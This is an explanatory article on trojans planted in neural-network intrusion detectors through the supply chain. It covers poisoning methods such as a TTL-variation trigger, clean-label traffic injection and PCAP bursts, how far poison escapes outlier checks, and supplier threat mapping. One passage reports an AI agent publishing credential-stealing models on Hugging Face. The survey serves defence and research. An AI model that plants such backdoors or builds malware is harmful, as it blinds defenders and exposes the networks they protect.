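# Trojans planted in deep-learning intrusion detection systems through the supply chain

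## What a learned intrusion detector is and what a trojan does to it

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software or hardware that watches network traffic and raises an alert when the traffic looks like an attack. Many systems use hand-written rules. A learned detector uses a model, here mainly a neural network, trained on examples of harmless and malicious traffic. A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour in such a model, or in the hardware that runs it, that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In an intrusion detector, the trojan usually causes an attack to be labelled as benign. An attacker who knows the trigger can get attacks past the detector, which works normally on all other traffic.

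Few organisations make every part of a learned detector themselves. Training takes large datasets and a lot of computing power, so Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, assume that a security company trains the model and sells it, alone or inside a complete product. They question whether the buyer can always trust that company, which might build in a way to bypass its own detector for profit or because a government demands it. The same question applies to the company's suppliers of data, code and chips.

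### From packets to an alert

This section follows one connection from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, a public collection of recorded traffic. On the afternoon of 4 July 2017, an attacking machine spent an hour guessing passwords for SSH, the encrypted remote-login service, on a web server. A mirror port on the network copied every packet to a storage server.

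A program called the feature extractor then groups the packets into flows. A flow is a summary record of the packets exchanged between two endpoints. Five values identify it: the two IP addresses, two port numbers and the transport protocol (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*). All the packets of one login connection share these values, so they end up in one record.

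The flow record holds features, which are single numbers or categories such as the duration, the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction, and the gaps between packets. It doesn't include the packets' contents. CICFlowMeter, the tool used to extract features for CIC-IDS-2017, computes more than 80 of them per flow. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) attributes the move towards flow records to encryption, privacy rules and the volume of traffic. For an SSH connection there is little choice anyway, because the content can't be read from outside.

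Features come in different units, so the next step rescales them. A common method subtracts each feature's average in the training data and divides by its standard deviation. If the training flows lasted 10 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 20, a flow of 50 seconds becomes (50 − 10) / 20 = 2. The deployed detector needs these averages and standard deviations for as long as it runs.

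The scaled features enter the neural network. Each node multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and typically passes on the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, built a small detector of this kind with 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. The last node of a two-class detector turns its sum into a score between 0 and 1. Here, the score would express how strongly the login flow resembles the malicious examples from training.

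The detector raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. A low threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, and the choice is harder because attacks are rare. On a network with 1,000,000 flows a day, 100 of them malicious, a detector that catches 99% of the malicious flows and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones produces 99 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alert in eleven is real. El Mahdaouy and colleagues cite this base-rate problem as the reason even accurate detectors can overwhelm analysts. It also gives operators good reason to prefer a detector that raises fewer alerts, and a trojan slightly reduces the number a detector raises.

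### Where the weights come from

Training sets the weights, and it needs flows with labels. The makers of CIC-IDS-2017 knew which attack they had run at which hour and between which machines, so they could label flows by time, address, port and protocol. The training program runs batches of labelled flows through the network, measures the error with a loss function, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, write the aim as a choice of weights θ that minimises

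Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ ),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, f the network and ℓ the loss. Nothing in this sum refers to what an attack is. If the examples consistently pair some odd pattern with the label "benign", the lowest loss goes to a network that treats the pattern as benign, no matter who put it there or why.

A signature rule against the password guessing, by contrast, might call for an alert when one address opens more than a set number of SSH connections in a minute. An analyst can read that rule and see why it fired, and an exception for some favoured address would be a visible line in a file. But somebody has to know the attack before they can write a rule for it. Learned detectors can react to variants that no rule covers, which El Mahdaouy and colleagues give as a main reason for the shift towards them. However, no one can find an exception for a favoured address by reading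 a detector's 10,500 weights.

### A definition, and three measures

Write f for the detector, x for the features of a flow and y for its correct label. Write T(x) for the same flow with the trigger added, and ỹ for the label that the attacker wants, usually "benign". The detector has a trojan if, for nearly all of the inputs that the attacker cares about,

f(x) = y  and  f(T(x)) = ỹ.

Tol and colleagues define a backdoor in almost this form, with the trigger as a small addition to the input. Høyheim and colleagues also describe replacement triggers, which replace the values of certain features with fixed ones. A buyer who tests the detector on ordinary traffic checks only the first equation, and a competent attacker will have made sure it holds.

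Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the detector labels correctly. Suppose a test set has 9,900 benign and 100 malicious flows, and the detector labels 9,880 of the benign and 90 of the malicious ones correctly. Its clean accuracy is 9,970 / 10,000, or 99.7%. A detector that called everything benign would score 99% on the same data, so clean accuracy is of little use without the detection rate for attacks.

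Attack success rate is the share of malicious inputs carrying the trigger that the detector labels benign. If 200 malicious flows carry the trigger and 190 pass as benign, the rate is 95%. The rate should be compared with a baseline, because a detector without a trojan also misses some attacks. If 20 of those 190 flows would have passed without the trigger, the trojan accounts for the other 170.

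The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered or supplied, so 5,000 flows out of 500,000 is 1%. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted working backdoors at a rate of only 0.001%, or ten flows in a million. Published rates may be measured differently. In experiments by Ariffin and colleagues, the "poison rate" for one attack is the size of a store of old examples kept for retraining, all of which the attacker corrupts.

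Høyheim and colleagues report all three numbers for one detector. With a trigger in 1% of the data, clean accuracy was 99.38% and the attack success rate was 99.86%. When they added the trigger to both benign and malicious test flows, the detector recognised only 5.19% of the malicious ones, compared with 91.34% without the trigger. That implies an attack success rate closer to 95%. Overall accuracy on the triggered flows was still 97.79% because so few of them were malicious.

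### How a trojan differs from evasion and from ordinary poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters only the input, looking for a version of the attack that the model misclassifies. With a trojan, someone has changed the model beforehand, through its data, its weights or another part of its development. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor poisoning is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both training data and test data. The trigger has to be planted and later sent, though not necessarily by the same person.

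A trojan and an ordinary weakness to evasion can look alike from the outside. Researchers have found single small changes that fool a clean image classifier on most images, and such a change would satisfy both equations above. Spelter and colleagues found a similar problem with flows. Clean detectors often react strongly to changes in one feature, so a strong reaction alone does not prove that anyone planted a trojan. The two differ in how the weakness got there, and this affects the remedy, because a clean copy from another source gets rid of a trojan but may well have the same weaknesses to evasion.

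Poisoning can also aim to degrade a detector's overall performance. NIST calls this availability poisoning and observes that ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal it. Ariffin and colleagues tried both this and a backdoor on one detector. Scrambling the labels of its stored examples cut accuracy from 0.9995 to 0.0053. A backdoor in the same store let through 95 to 100% of the flows with the trigger while overall accuracy stayed above 0.97. An operator with a trusted earlier figure might investigate a drop from 0.9995 towards 0.97, but a buyer without one would probably be satisfied with 0.97.

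### Why the trigger has to exist in real packets

Much of the research on trojans concerns image classifiers, where the trigger can be a small patch in the corner of a picture. The classifier receives the pixels directly, so whatever the attacker draws reaches the model. A flow-based detector f receives only the features that an extractor g computes from a series of packets p. Its verdict is f(g(p)), so a trigger in the packets must still be detectable in those features to reach the model.

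The attacker must therefore meet two requirements, which Bachl and colleagues state. The detector must be able to recognise the pattern reliably in the features, and the attacker must be able to generate real traffic that produces those features. A secret word in the payload fails the first requirement because a flow record has no payload. Many edits to a feature table fail the second because features depend on one another. For example, a flow of 10 packets in 5 seconds has a rate of 2 packets per second, so no real traffic can have that count, that duration and a rate of 50 packets per second. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) calls this problem-space mapping, which means turning a wanted change in features back into valid traffic.

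Two kinds of trigger pass both tests in the published experiments. One is timing, because a sender can choose when to send each packet. The other is the time-to-live (TTL), a counter in every IP packet that limits how many routers the packet may cross. Bachl and colleagues changed the TTL of a flow's first packet by one. In a flow of ten packets, this raises the standard deviation of the TTL from 0 to 0.3. In benign traffic the standard deviation is almost always 0, with only 965 exceptions among more than 2.3 million flows in CIC-IDS-2017. Routers normally preserve the difference between packets because each router lowers every packet's TTL by the same amount. A fixed TTL value is less reliable as a trigger because the value that arrives depends on the route. A firewall that rewrites the TTL would erase both TTL triggers before they reached a sensor behind it.

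Experiments that edit single features in a table, such as the one by Spelter and colleagues, show what a model can learn from poisoned data, but not whether an attacker could send matching traffic on a live network. For timing features, an attacker plausibly could, with some side effects on related features.

### The datasets behind the numbers

Three public datasets recur in this research.

- UNSW-NB15 comes from UNSW Canberra in Australia, which used a traffic generator to mix normal activity with nine types of attack and published 2,540,044 records with 49 features.
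- CIC-IDS-2017, the source of the password-guessing example, covers five days of traffic in July 2017 from 25 simulated users, with attacks on four of the days.
- NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of the KDD'99 dataset, in which Tavallaee, Lu and colleagues had found a huge number of redundant records in 2009.

All three have known weaknesses. CIC-IDS-2017 is still one of the most used benchmarks, according to *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), despite documented errors in how its flows were built and labelled. A corrected release exists. Bachl and colleagues found that attack and benign traffic have different average TTLs in both UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2017. FKIE-CAD's *KDD Cup 1999*, a catalogue entry from a German cyber-defence research group, reports that TTL alone was often enough to identify the attacks in the data underlying KDD'99. A detector can therefore learn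 to rely on TTL by accident, so an analyst who finds this dependence has not necessarily found a trojan.

The University of New Brunswick (UNB), which publishes the NSL-KDD dataset, lists it as unavailable, and FKIE-CAD points to an unofficial copy in an individual's online repository.

### The parts of a deployed detector

The verdict on the login flow depended on more than the weights. A deployed detector has at least these parts:

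| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Traffic data | Provides the examples from which training derives the weights |
| Labels | Mark each training flow as benign or as an attack |
| Feature extractor | Turns packets into flows and features, during training and again in live use |
| Scaling values | Put the features on a common scale |
| Weights | Turn scaled features into a score |
| Libraries | Train the network, load the model file and do the arithmetic |
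| Converter or compiler | Rewrites the trained model for a particular chip |
| Chip | Carries out the calculations |
| Updates | Replace any of the above later, or retrain the model on new traffic |

Two feature extractors can describe the same packets differently. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) applied an extractor called HERA to the UNSW-NB15 traffic. Although HERA relies on Argus, one of the programs the dataset's creators used, it matched only 33 of the 49 original features.

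A trojan can enter later in the supply chain even if the data and training were sound. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) inserted a backdoor while a compiler was translating a trained network, so inspecting the training data or original weights could not have revealed it. Tol and colleagues attacked at an even later stage, altering an image classifier in the memory of a running machine without changing the stored model file.

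## Working out which suppliers could plant a trojan

Every part of a deployed detector comes from a supplier, who often got pieces of it from other suppliers. A buyer can assess its exposure by listing these suppliers and working out what each could do. Most of this work is going through purchase records and download logs.

1. List the parts, from traffic data to updates, and write down who delivered the copy in use. For NSL-KDD this may be the owner of the unofficial copy, not the university.
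2. Ask each supplier who its own suppliers are. If nobody will answer, write "unknown".
3. For each party, note what it can change, what it would have to know to plant a working trojan, and whether it would need an accomplice.
4. Note who could send the trigger. If the sensor faces the internet, almost anyone could. On an internal network, an attacker needs a foothold first.
5. Note when each part arrived, because anything built with it afterwards may carry the same problem.

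The fifth step draws on *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025), which defines the point of infection as the earliest stage that an attacker compromised. If a firm installed a malicious library in March and trained a detector with it in June, the infection dates from March, and every model the firm has trained since then is suspect. Vyas and colleagues tried two attacks on agents that play Atari games. In one, they altered a software component that stores the agent's experience during training, so every model trained or retrained with that component picks up the backdoor. In the other, they edited the weights of a finished model without access to its training or test data. Game-playing agents are very different from detectors, but both attacks needed far less access than full control of training.

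The table covers the same questions for a learned detector. "Alone" refers to planting the trojan, not to sending the trigger. The chip row is the least certain.

| Supplier | What it can change | What it must know | Can it act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset host | Flows and their labels | Which features the detector will probably use, and what normal traffic looks like | Yes, if the buyer trains on the labels as they come |
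| Labelling firm | Labels only | Which flows contain a pattern that an attacker could reproduce | Sometimes. If no such pattern exists in the data, someone else has to put it there |
| Detector vendor | Data, code and weights, and usually hardware and updates | Nothing beyond what it already has | Yes |
| Model hub, or someone who uploads to it | The model file, including any code that runs when it loads | The order and scaling of the features | Yes |
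| Library maintainer | Feature extraction, training or the calculations in live use | The format of the data or model | Yes |
| Chip designer or foundry | Calculations and stored values while the detector runs | How the model and its inputs will look on the chip | Possibly. A foundry that knows nothing about the model would probably need help |
| Update channel | Any part that an update can replace | The installed version, and how to get past any signature check | Yes, if it holds the signing key or the device doesn't check signatures |
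| Outsider whose traffic ends up in the training data | Adds flows, but can't edit other people's traffic or choose labels | Which features matter to the detector | Yes |

The outsider in the last row isn't a supplier but could also plant a trojan. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* studies this attacker, who needs a small amount of labelled traffic similar to the victim's. The attacker can work out which features matter by querying the detector, or by training a stand-in model without using the detector at all.

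### Which attacker is realistic

Researchers disagree about which of these parties deserves the most attention. Bachl and colleagues assume that the company selling the detector may be the attacker. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* calls the idea of an attacker who trains the model and hands it over "rapidly becoming obsolete", at least in cybersecurity. Security vendors have grown reluctant to trust outside model providers, it argues, which leaves an attacker who can only contribute data.

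Høyheim and colleagues also study poisoned data, but let the attacker change the labels. They argue that good labelled data is scarce, so even a military user may have to train on open datasets or adapt a model trained on other data. Their scenarios include a poisoned upload to a data-sharing site such as Zenodo or Kaggle, a fake copy of a dataset's website, and a bribed labelling firm. They don't report that any of these has happened.

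Part of this disagreement is about who the victim is. For Bachl and colleagues it is the customer, whereas *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* mostly covers attacks on the company that builds the detector. A vendor can refuse every outside model and still sell its customers a trojan, so even if vendors have become as careful as the paper predicts, that doesn't help a customer who distrusts the vendor.

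Recent surveys suggest that many customers do run whatever the vendor ships. SANS (2025), a security training organisation, found that 42% of security operations centres, the teams that monitor networks for attacks, use AI or machine-learning tools "out of the box" with no customisation. In a later edition of the survey, which drew 444 responses, about four in five practitioners used such tools in their daily work, but only around a third of their teams had built them into a defined workflow with consistent validation, according to Help Net Security's *The SOC's visibility gap comes down to staffing*. Both surveys cover AI tools of every kind, so the shares for intrusion detectors could be quite different. The claim about obsolescence also depends on how vendors train their models, which these figures don't show.

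The argument from scarce data is plausible, and researchers' continued use of CIC-IDS-2017 fits it. But researchers need a common benchmark, which operators can do without. A detector trained only on such an old dataset would probably do badly on a modern network, so an operator is more likely to mix public data with its own. Poisoning the public data could still be enough for an attacker, given how few flows Spelter and colleagues had to poison.

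People who work with machine learning also seem to worry about data. Participants in the user study *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) rated data tampering and information disclosure as the most critical threats to existing models. These ratings reflect concern and don't measure how often tampering happens.

The right threat model seems to depend mainly on how an organization gets its detector. The malicious vendor matters most to organizations that buy a finished product, while the poisoned public dataset matters most to those that train their own. The outsider who contributes traffic matters to both, because vendors also need training data.

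### Documented attacks on packages and model hubs

Attackers have repeatedly compromised software that people use to build and run neural networks. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository that Python's standard installer uses by default. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, hosted a package of the same name on their own server, but the installer gave priority to the one on PyPI. They warned everyone who had used that installer to get PyTorch's nightly test version for Linux between 25 and 30 December. The malicious package could upload login keys and other files from a user's computer. It didn't affect PyTorch's stable releases.

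Two years later, an attacker broke into the release process of Ultralytics, a machine-learning package. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) lists four malicious versions. The attacker published some through the project's automated build and the rest with an old access token that nobody had revoked. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the versions installed a cryptocurrency miner and stayed available for more than 12 hours.

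The largest of these package attacks with a published download count hit LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models, on 24 March 2026. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a window of about 40 minutes, and Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. These download counts don't measure the number of victims, because automated systems can download the same package many times.

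The attacker got in through Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM used to scan its own software for security problems. Here a security practice added the supplier that let the attacker in, which complicates the view that stricter security practices will prevent this kind of attack.

PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training PyTorch models, is closer to what a detector's developer might use. On 30 April 2026, its maintainers warned that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that appeared to steal credentials (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-508*, 2026). Bachl and colleagues built their neural network in PyTorch, so a compromise like this could plausibly reach someone who trains a detector.

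Model hubs have had similar trouble. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, a public site that hosts millions of models. A script in the fake stole passwords and other credentials from Windows machines. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though the company considers the number almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the model, 657 had names that looked automatically generated.

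In November 2026 an AI agent published credential-stealing models on Hugging Face. The site disabled all 13 repositories that day, and the security company JFrog found no real victim, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face itself has also been attacked. It confirmed in July that it had been hit by an attack powered by an AI agent, Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *This one was different from anything we had handled before*.

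Estimates of how many uploads are malicious differ widely. The Next Web (2026) reported that the security firm Protect AI had flagged unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of more than four million models, or about 1.3%. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reported that another firm, malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious models, which had 2,428 downloads in total. Protect AI's figure includes anything suspicious, while malspark looked for a few specific tricks, such as programs hidden at the end of a model file, and would have missed a trojan in the weights.

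### No confirmed case in a deployed detector

None of these reports describes a trojan in a deployed intrusion detector. The investigators were looking for malware in packages and on hubs, so the lack of reported cases is weaker evidence that such trojans are absent than a test of many detectors that found none. TrendAI, which sells security products, lists four cases in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, none involving an intrusion detector. The nearest is a 2023 case study of tampering with models through the online registries that distribute them.

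The attackers' choices are some evidence that criminals prefer quick profits. Whoever controlled the malicious PyTorch Lightning versions could in principle have interfered with the models people trained, but the code apparently tried to steal credentials. The Ultralytics attacker mined cryptocurrency. A trojan in a detector is useful only if the attacker later wants to get into a network that uses it. A government planning an intrusion might find one worth planting, and would have good reason to keep it secret.

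How much the lack of cases shows depends on how likely anyone would be to notice one. Suppose k deployed detectors contain trojans, and each has an independent probability d of someone finding the trojan and publishing the fact. The chance of no public case is then

(1 − d)ᵏ.

With five such detectors and d = 50%, the chance of hearing nothing is only 3%, but with 50 detectors and d = 1%, it is still 61%.

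Nobody knows the value of d, but it is probably low. A trojan in the weights leaves no code for an investigator to read, unlike malware that steals credentials, which also has to send them somewhere. TrendAI notes that ordinary code scanning and lists of software components are poorly suited to finding such a trojan. In use, its main visible effect is a missing alert. A company that found one might also prefer not to announce it. So the public record is evidence against trojans that are both common and easy to spot, but it can't rule out a few well-hidden ones, and it gives a buyer no basis for estimating how many there are.

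### Two buyers

Suppose a firm trains its own detector on CIC-IDS-2017 and some of its own traffic, using PyTorch on an ordinary server. Its staff label that traffic, and it doesn't start from anyone else's model, so it can rule out labelling firms and model hubs.

Whoever supplied the firm's copy of CIC-IDS-2017 ranks first among the possible sources of a trojan, because that party could have changed flows and labels together. Tampering is harder to notice because a corrected release of the dataset exists, so a copy that differs from the original isn't suspicious in itself. Outsiders could also have added flows to the traffic the firm recorded.

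Library maintainers come next. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version automatically, and Willison cites a finding that 88% of the 2,337 packages depending on LiteLLM had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. A firm that fetches the latest versions automatically would install a compromised training library within hours of its release. The chip is probably a smaller concern, because the maker of a general-purpose processor has little way of knowing that this detector will run on it.

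The other firm buys a sealed appliance, with the model, software and chip in one box. Its records list only the vendor and the update channel, which the vendor probably runs. They omit the vendor's own sources of data, libraries and chips. The buyer should ask where the training traffic came from, who labelled it, whether the model started from someone else's weights, who made the chip, and who can sign an update. It should mark anything the vendor won't answer as an unknown on the map.

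The appliance buyer may still be better off in some respects. A large vendor might check its datasets and libraries more carefully than a small firm would, and it has a contract and a reputation to lose, unlike a stranger who uploads a dataset. But if the vendor is the attacker, or misses a trojan further up the chain, the buyer can only send traffic through the box and see which alerts come out. A firm that trained its own detector could also examine the data, code and weights, and retrain from a different copy of the dataset.

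## Training traffic: how poisoned data plants a trigger

Whoever supplies the training traffic can plant a trojan without editing the detector's code or weights. Researchers have done this in several ways, which differ mainly in whether the attacker can change labels and whether the trigger could appear in packets on a real network.

### Why a few marked flows are enough

The last node of a detector adds up the evidence from a flow's features into a sum s and converts it to a score p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A flow with s = 5 scores 0.993 and counts as malicious, while a flow with s = −5 scores 0.007. If the node also has an input t, which is 1 when the flow carries the attacker's mark and 0 otherwise, the sum becomes s + wt, where w is the weight on t. This weight starts at zero.

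With cross-entropy, the usual loss function for two classes, the slope of the total loss with respect to w is

Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) tᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for a flow labelled malicious and 0 for one labelled benign. Flows without the mark drop out of this sum because their t is 0. The marked flows all have the label "benign", so each adds a positive amount, and every training step lowers w. Nothing raises it again unless some marked flows have the label "malicious".

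How far w falls depends on where the marked flows came from. Suppose the attacker takes real attack flows with s = 5, marks them and changes their labels to "benign". The detector is badly wrong about them at first, and the loss stays high until w is well below −5. Training can't fix the error by lowering s, because thousands of unmarked attacks with the same features need a high s. If w ends up at −10, any marked attack with s = 5 gets a sum of −5 and passes as benign.

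In clean-label poisoning, every altered example keeps its correct label, so the attacker can only mark flows that really are benign. Their other features already give them s = −5, so each one adds only about 1/150 as much to the slope as a relabelled attack does. Both kinds count equally at the start of training, when all scores are near 0.5, but the difference grows as the detector learns to recognise benign traffic by its other features. If w only falls to −2, a marked attack still scores 0.95 and raises an alert. Clean-label attacks therefore tend to need more poisoned data, or a trigger built from features that the detector already relies on.

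A real network has hidden layers and can learn combinations of features, but the principle is similar. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that the poisoned examples form a dense patch in the space of possible inputs, and training moves the model's decision boundary to accommodate them. This works best where the patch is dense, where few ordinary examples lie nearby, or where the model has little confidence in its decision. They studied malicious programs, not traffic, but their explanation doesn't depend on what the features measure.

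### The time-to-live trigger

Bachl and colleagues used variation in the time-to-live (TTL) within a flow as their trigger because such variation is rare in ordinary traffic. It occurred in 965 flows in CIC-IDS-2017 and in only 7 of the more than two million flows in UNSW-NB15.

The trigger is a change of one in the TTL of the flow's first packet. Take ten packets that would all arrive with TTL 64, and raise one of them to 65. The mean becomes (9 × 64 + 65) / 10 = 64.1. Nine packets are now 0.1 below the mean and one is 0.9 above it, so the variance is

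(9 × 0.1² + 0.9²) / 10 = 0.09,

and the standard deviation is √0.09 = 0.3. The maximum also rises from 64 to 65. For a flow of n packets the standard deviation is √(n − 1) / n, which gives 0.5 for two packets and about 0.1 for a hundred. A flow of one packet can't vary at all.

Scaling allows a value as small as 0.3 to matter beside byte counts in the thousands. Suppose a share q of the training flows has the value 0.3 and all the others have 0. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the marked flows a value of √((1 − q) / q). That is about 10 if 1% of the flows carry the trigger, and about 100 if only 0.01% do. A rarer trigger therefore reaches the network as a larger number, which probably makes up for some of the shortage of examples. Natural variation among the flows would reduce the effect, especially in CIC-IDS-2017.

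Bachl and colleagues trained a neural network with five layers of 512 nodes on each dataset:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Detection rate for ordinary attacks | Trojan success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.989 | 0.829 | 0.998 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 1.000 |

On UNSW-NB15, the detector misses about 17% of attacks even without the trigger, so the trojan accounts for roughly 83 percentage points of the 99.8% success rate. On CIC-IDS-2017, the trojan accounts for nearly all of the success rate. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was just as easy to poison, and the trojan's success rate rounded to 100.0% on both datasets.

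These detectors used TTL features only because the researchers added them to an existing feature list, where they looked like good candidates for a backdoor. The researchers note that this trojan only works if the detector uses several such features, and they advise against giving a model every available feature. A buyer can therefore rule out this trigger by choosing a detector that ignores TTL. But timing and volume could also serve as triggers, and it would be hard to build a flow-based detector without them.

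TTL also probably varies more often on real networks than in these two datasets. Zander, Armitage and Branch point out in *Covert channels in the IP Time To Live Field* that network equipment along the route also changes the TTL, and they designed a way of hiding messages that resembles this natural variation. A change of route mid-connection can have the same effect, and researchers have used the TTL to detect such changes, according to their *Dynamics of the IP Time To Live Field in Internet Traffic Flows*. On a network with more natural variation, some flows with a varying TTL would be attacks labelled "malicious", which would partly undo the poisoning. The poisoned flows would also be harder for an analyst to spot.

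### Poisoning without changing a label

Bachl and colleagues assume that the attacker can modify the training data, including its labels. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* tests what an outsider can do when all the labels are correct.

The detector in these experiments reads connection logs from Zeek, a widely used network monitoring program. It groups connections into 30-second windows, separately for each internal machine and destination port. The features summarize a whole window, for example by the total, smallest and largest number of bytes, or by the number of connections that used each protocol. The outsider can only add connections to a window, which can raise a total or a maximum and lower a minimum, but can't lower a total or a maximum or raise a minimum. The trigger therefore has to be one that added connections alone can produce.

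The attacker first estimates which features most influence the detector's verdict. One way is to use SHAP, an explanation method that divides a model's output for one input into a contribution from each feature. Adding up these contributions over many inputs ranks the features, but the attacker has to query the detector many times. The attacker can instead train a decision tree on similar data and see which features best separate the classes, which requires no queries to the detector. On average, the tree gave results at least as good as SHAP did, so keeping outsiders away from the detector would not have prevented the attack.

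The attacker then picks target values for the influential features, choosing high values from the malicious class so that adding traffic can reach them. This exact combination might not occur in real traffic, so the attacker searches recorded malicious windows for the closest match and takes from it an unbroken run of connections that produces the wanted features. Because the run is unbroken, the connections keep their original order and still fit together. Software on a machine the victim regards as harmless then makes the same connections while the victim is recording training data. Later, the malware makes them again alongside its real activity.

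In the basic version, the trigger is a piece of the malware's own traffic. The researchers assume that windows containing it keep the label "benign". That is plausible if the victim labels traffic by machine and time, as the makers of CIC-IDS-2017 did. It's less plausible if the victim uses signature rules or has analysts look at the connections, because either might recognise the malware. How well the attack works in practice could depend heavily on the labelling method.

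Two refinements make the trigger less conspicuous. The simpler one removes every connection that the target values don't require. The other generates new connections using a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of each value depends on a few others:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ).

Suppose the trigger needs TCP connections to port 80. The Bayesian network then draws a service usually seen on port 80, a connection state that fits the service, a packet count, and a byte count that fits the packet count. The trigger fields keep their values, while the other fields resemble benign traffic.

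### How much poison the clean-label attack needs

The main test used traffic from Neris, a botnet (a group of infected computers under an attacker's control), recorded on a university network along with normal traffic. The success rates count only windows that a clean model had classified correctly, so there is no baseline error rate to subtract.

Poisoning 0.1% of the training windows gave a success rate of up to 0.7 against gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees. At 1%, the rate reached 0.95. The neural network was harder to poison. Its success rate reached about 0.7 with the full trigger, 0.4 with the reduced one, and slightly more than 0.7 with the generated one. The F1 score on clean data, which combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct, fell by an average of less than 0.037 across the experiments.

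A third design, which took its features from an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it), was much more resistant. The attack's success rate was 0.013 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 0.066 at 1%, and 0.634 at 10%. The trigger also had to fill 50 of the 100 connections in each input. The researchers expected a drop in success because the autoencoder learns its features without regard to labels. The test covered only one such architecture, and the attack was designed for a different one, so the result doesn't establish that learned features are safer in general.

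The attack also worked on a second botnet dataset and on detectors that identify applications, where the goal was to pass off video traffic as chat or file transfer. Some of these datasets are very small; in the chat experiment, 0.1% of the training set was a single example.

The evidence that the poison is hard to find is mixed. The researchers trained Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding outliers, on clean data and used it to look for the poison at a poisoning rate of 1%. Its F1 scores were between 0.012 and 0.019, too low to be useful. They also measured how far poisoning changed the distribution of each log field, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The change was smaller than the distance of 0.24 between the ordinary training and test data. This second result is weak evidence, because replacing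 a field's values in 1% of all connections with values that had never occurred before would still give a distance of only about 0.07. Even an obvious trigger would therefore pass this test unless it added far more connections than that.

### Adding packets from one device

*PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) also keeps every label correct but works with individual packets. PCAP is the usual file format for recorded traffic. The attacker controls one device and contributes a recording of its benign traffic, with short bursts of extra packets inserted. The victim gets its malicious traffic from trusted sources. The bursts shift the packet size and timing statistics that the victim's own feature extractor computes from the recording. The attacker knows which features the extractor computes but has no access to it. To trigger the trojan, the attacker sends the same bursts along with the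 attack.

With 2% of the training data poisoned, success varied widely between attacks:

| Attack to be hidden | Trojan success | Labels to flip for full success without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Modbus flooding | 0.98 | 60% |
| ICMP flooding | 0.97 | 35% |
| TCP SYN flooding | 0.82 | 45% |
| Man in the middle | 0.78 | 40% |
| Fuzzing | 0.92 | 15% |
| Wiretapping | 0.95 | 35% |
| Mirai | 0.39 | 80% |

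Modbus is a protocol for industrial equipment, and flooding means overloading a device with messages. Mirai is malware that takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras. Chathoth and Lee suggest that the trojan did badly on Mirai because the dataset is small and comes from many devices that each sent few packets. One device would then contribute too few marked examples. They report that including traffic from all the devices improved success, but they label the 0.39 "All IP" in their results table, which suggests that this figure already includes every device. Success also rose when they shortened the delay between trigger packets by up to a tenth, so the original bursts may not have shifted the flow statistics enough. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments don't separate them.

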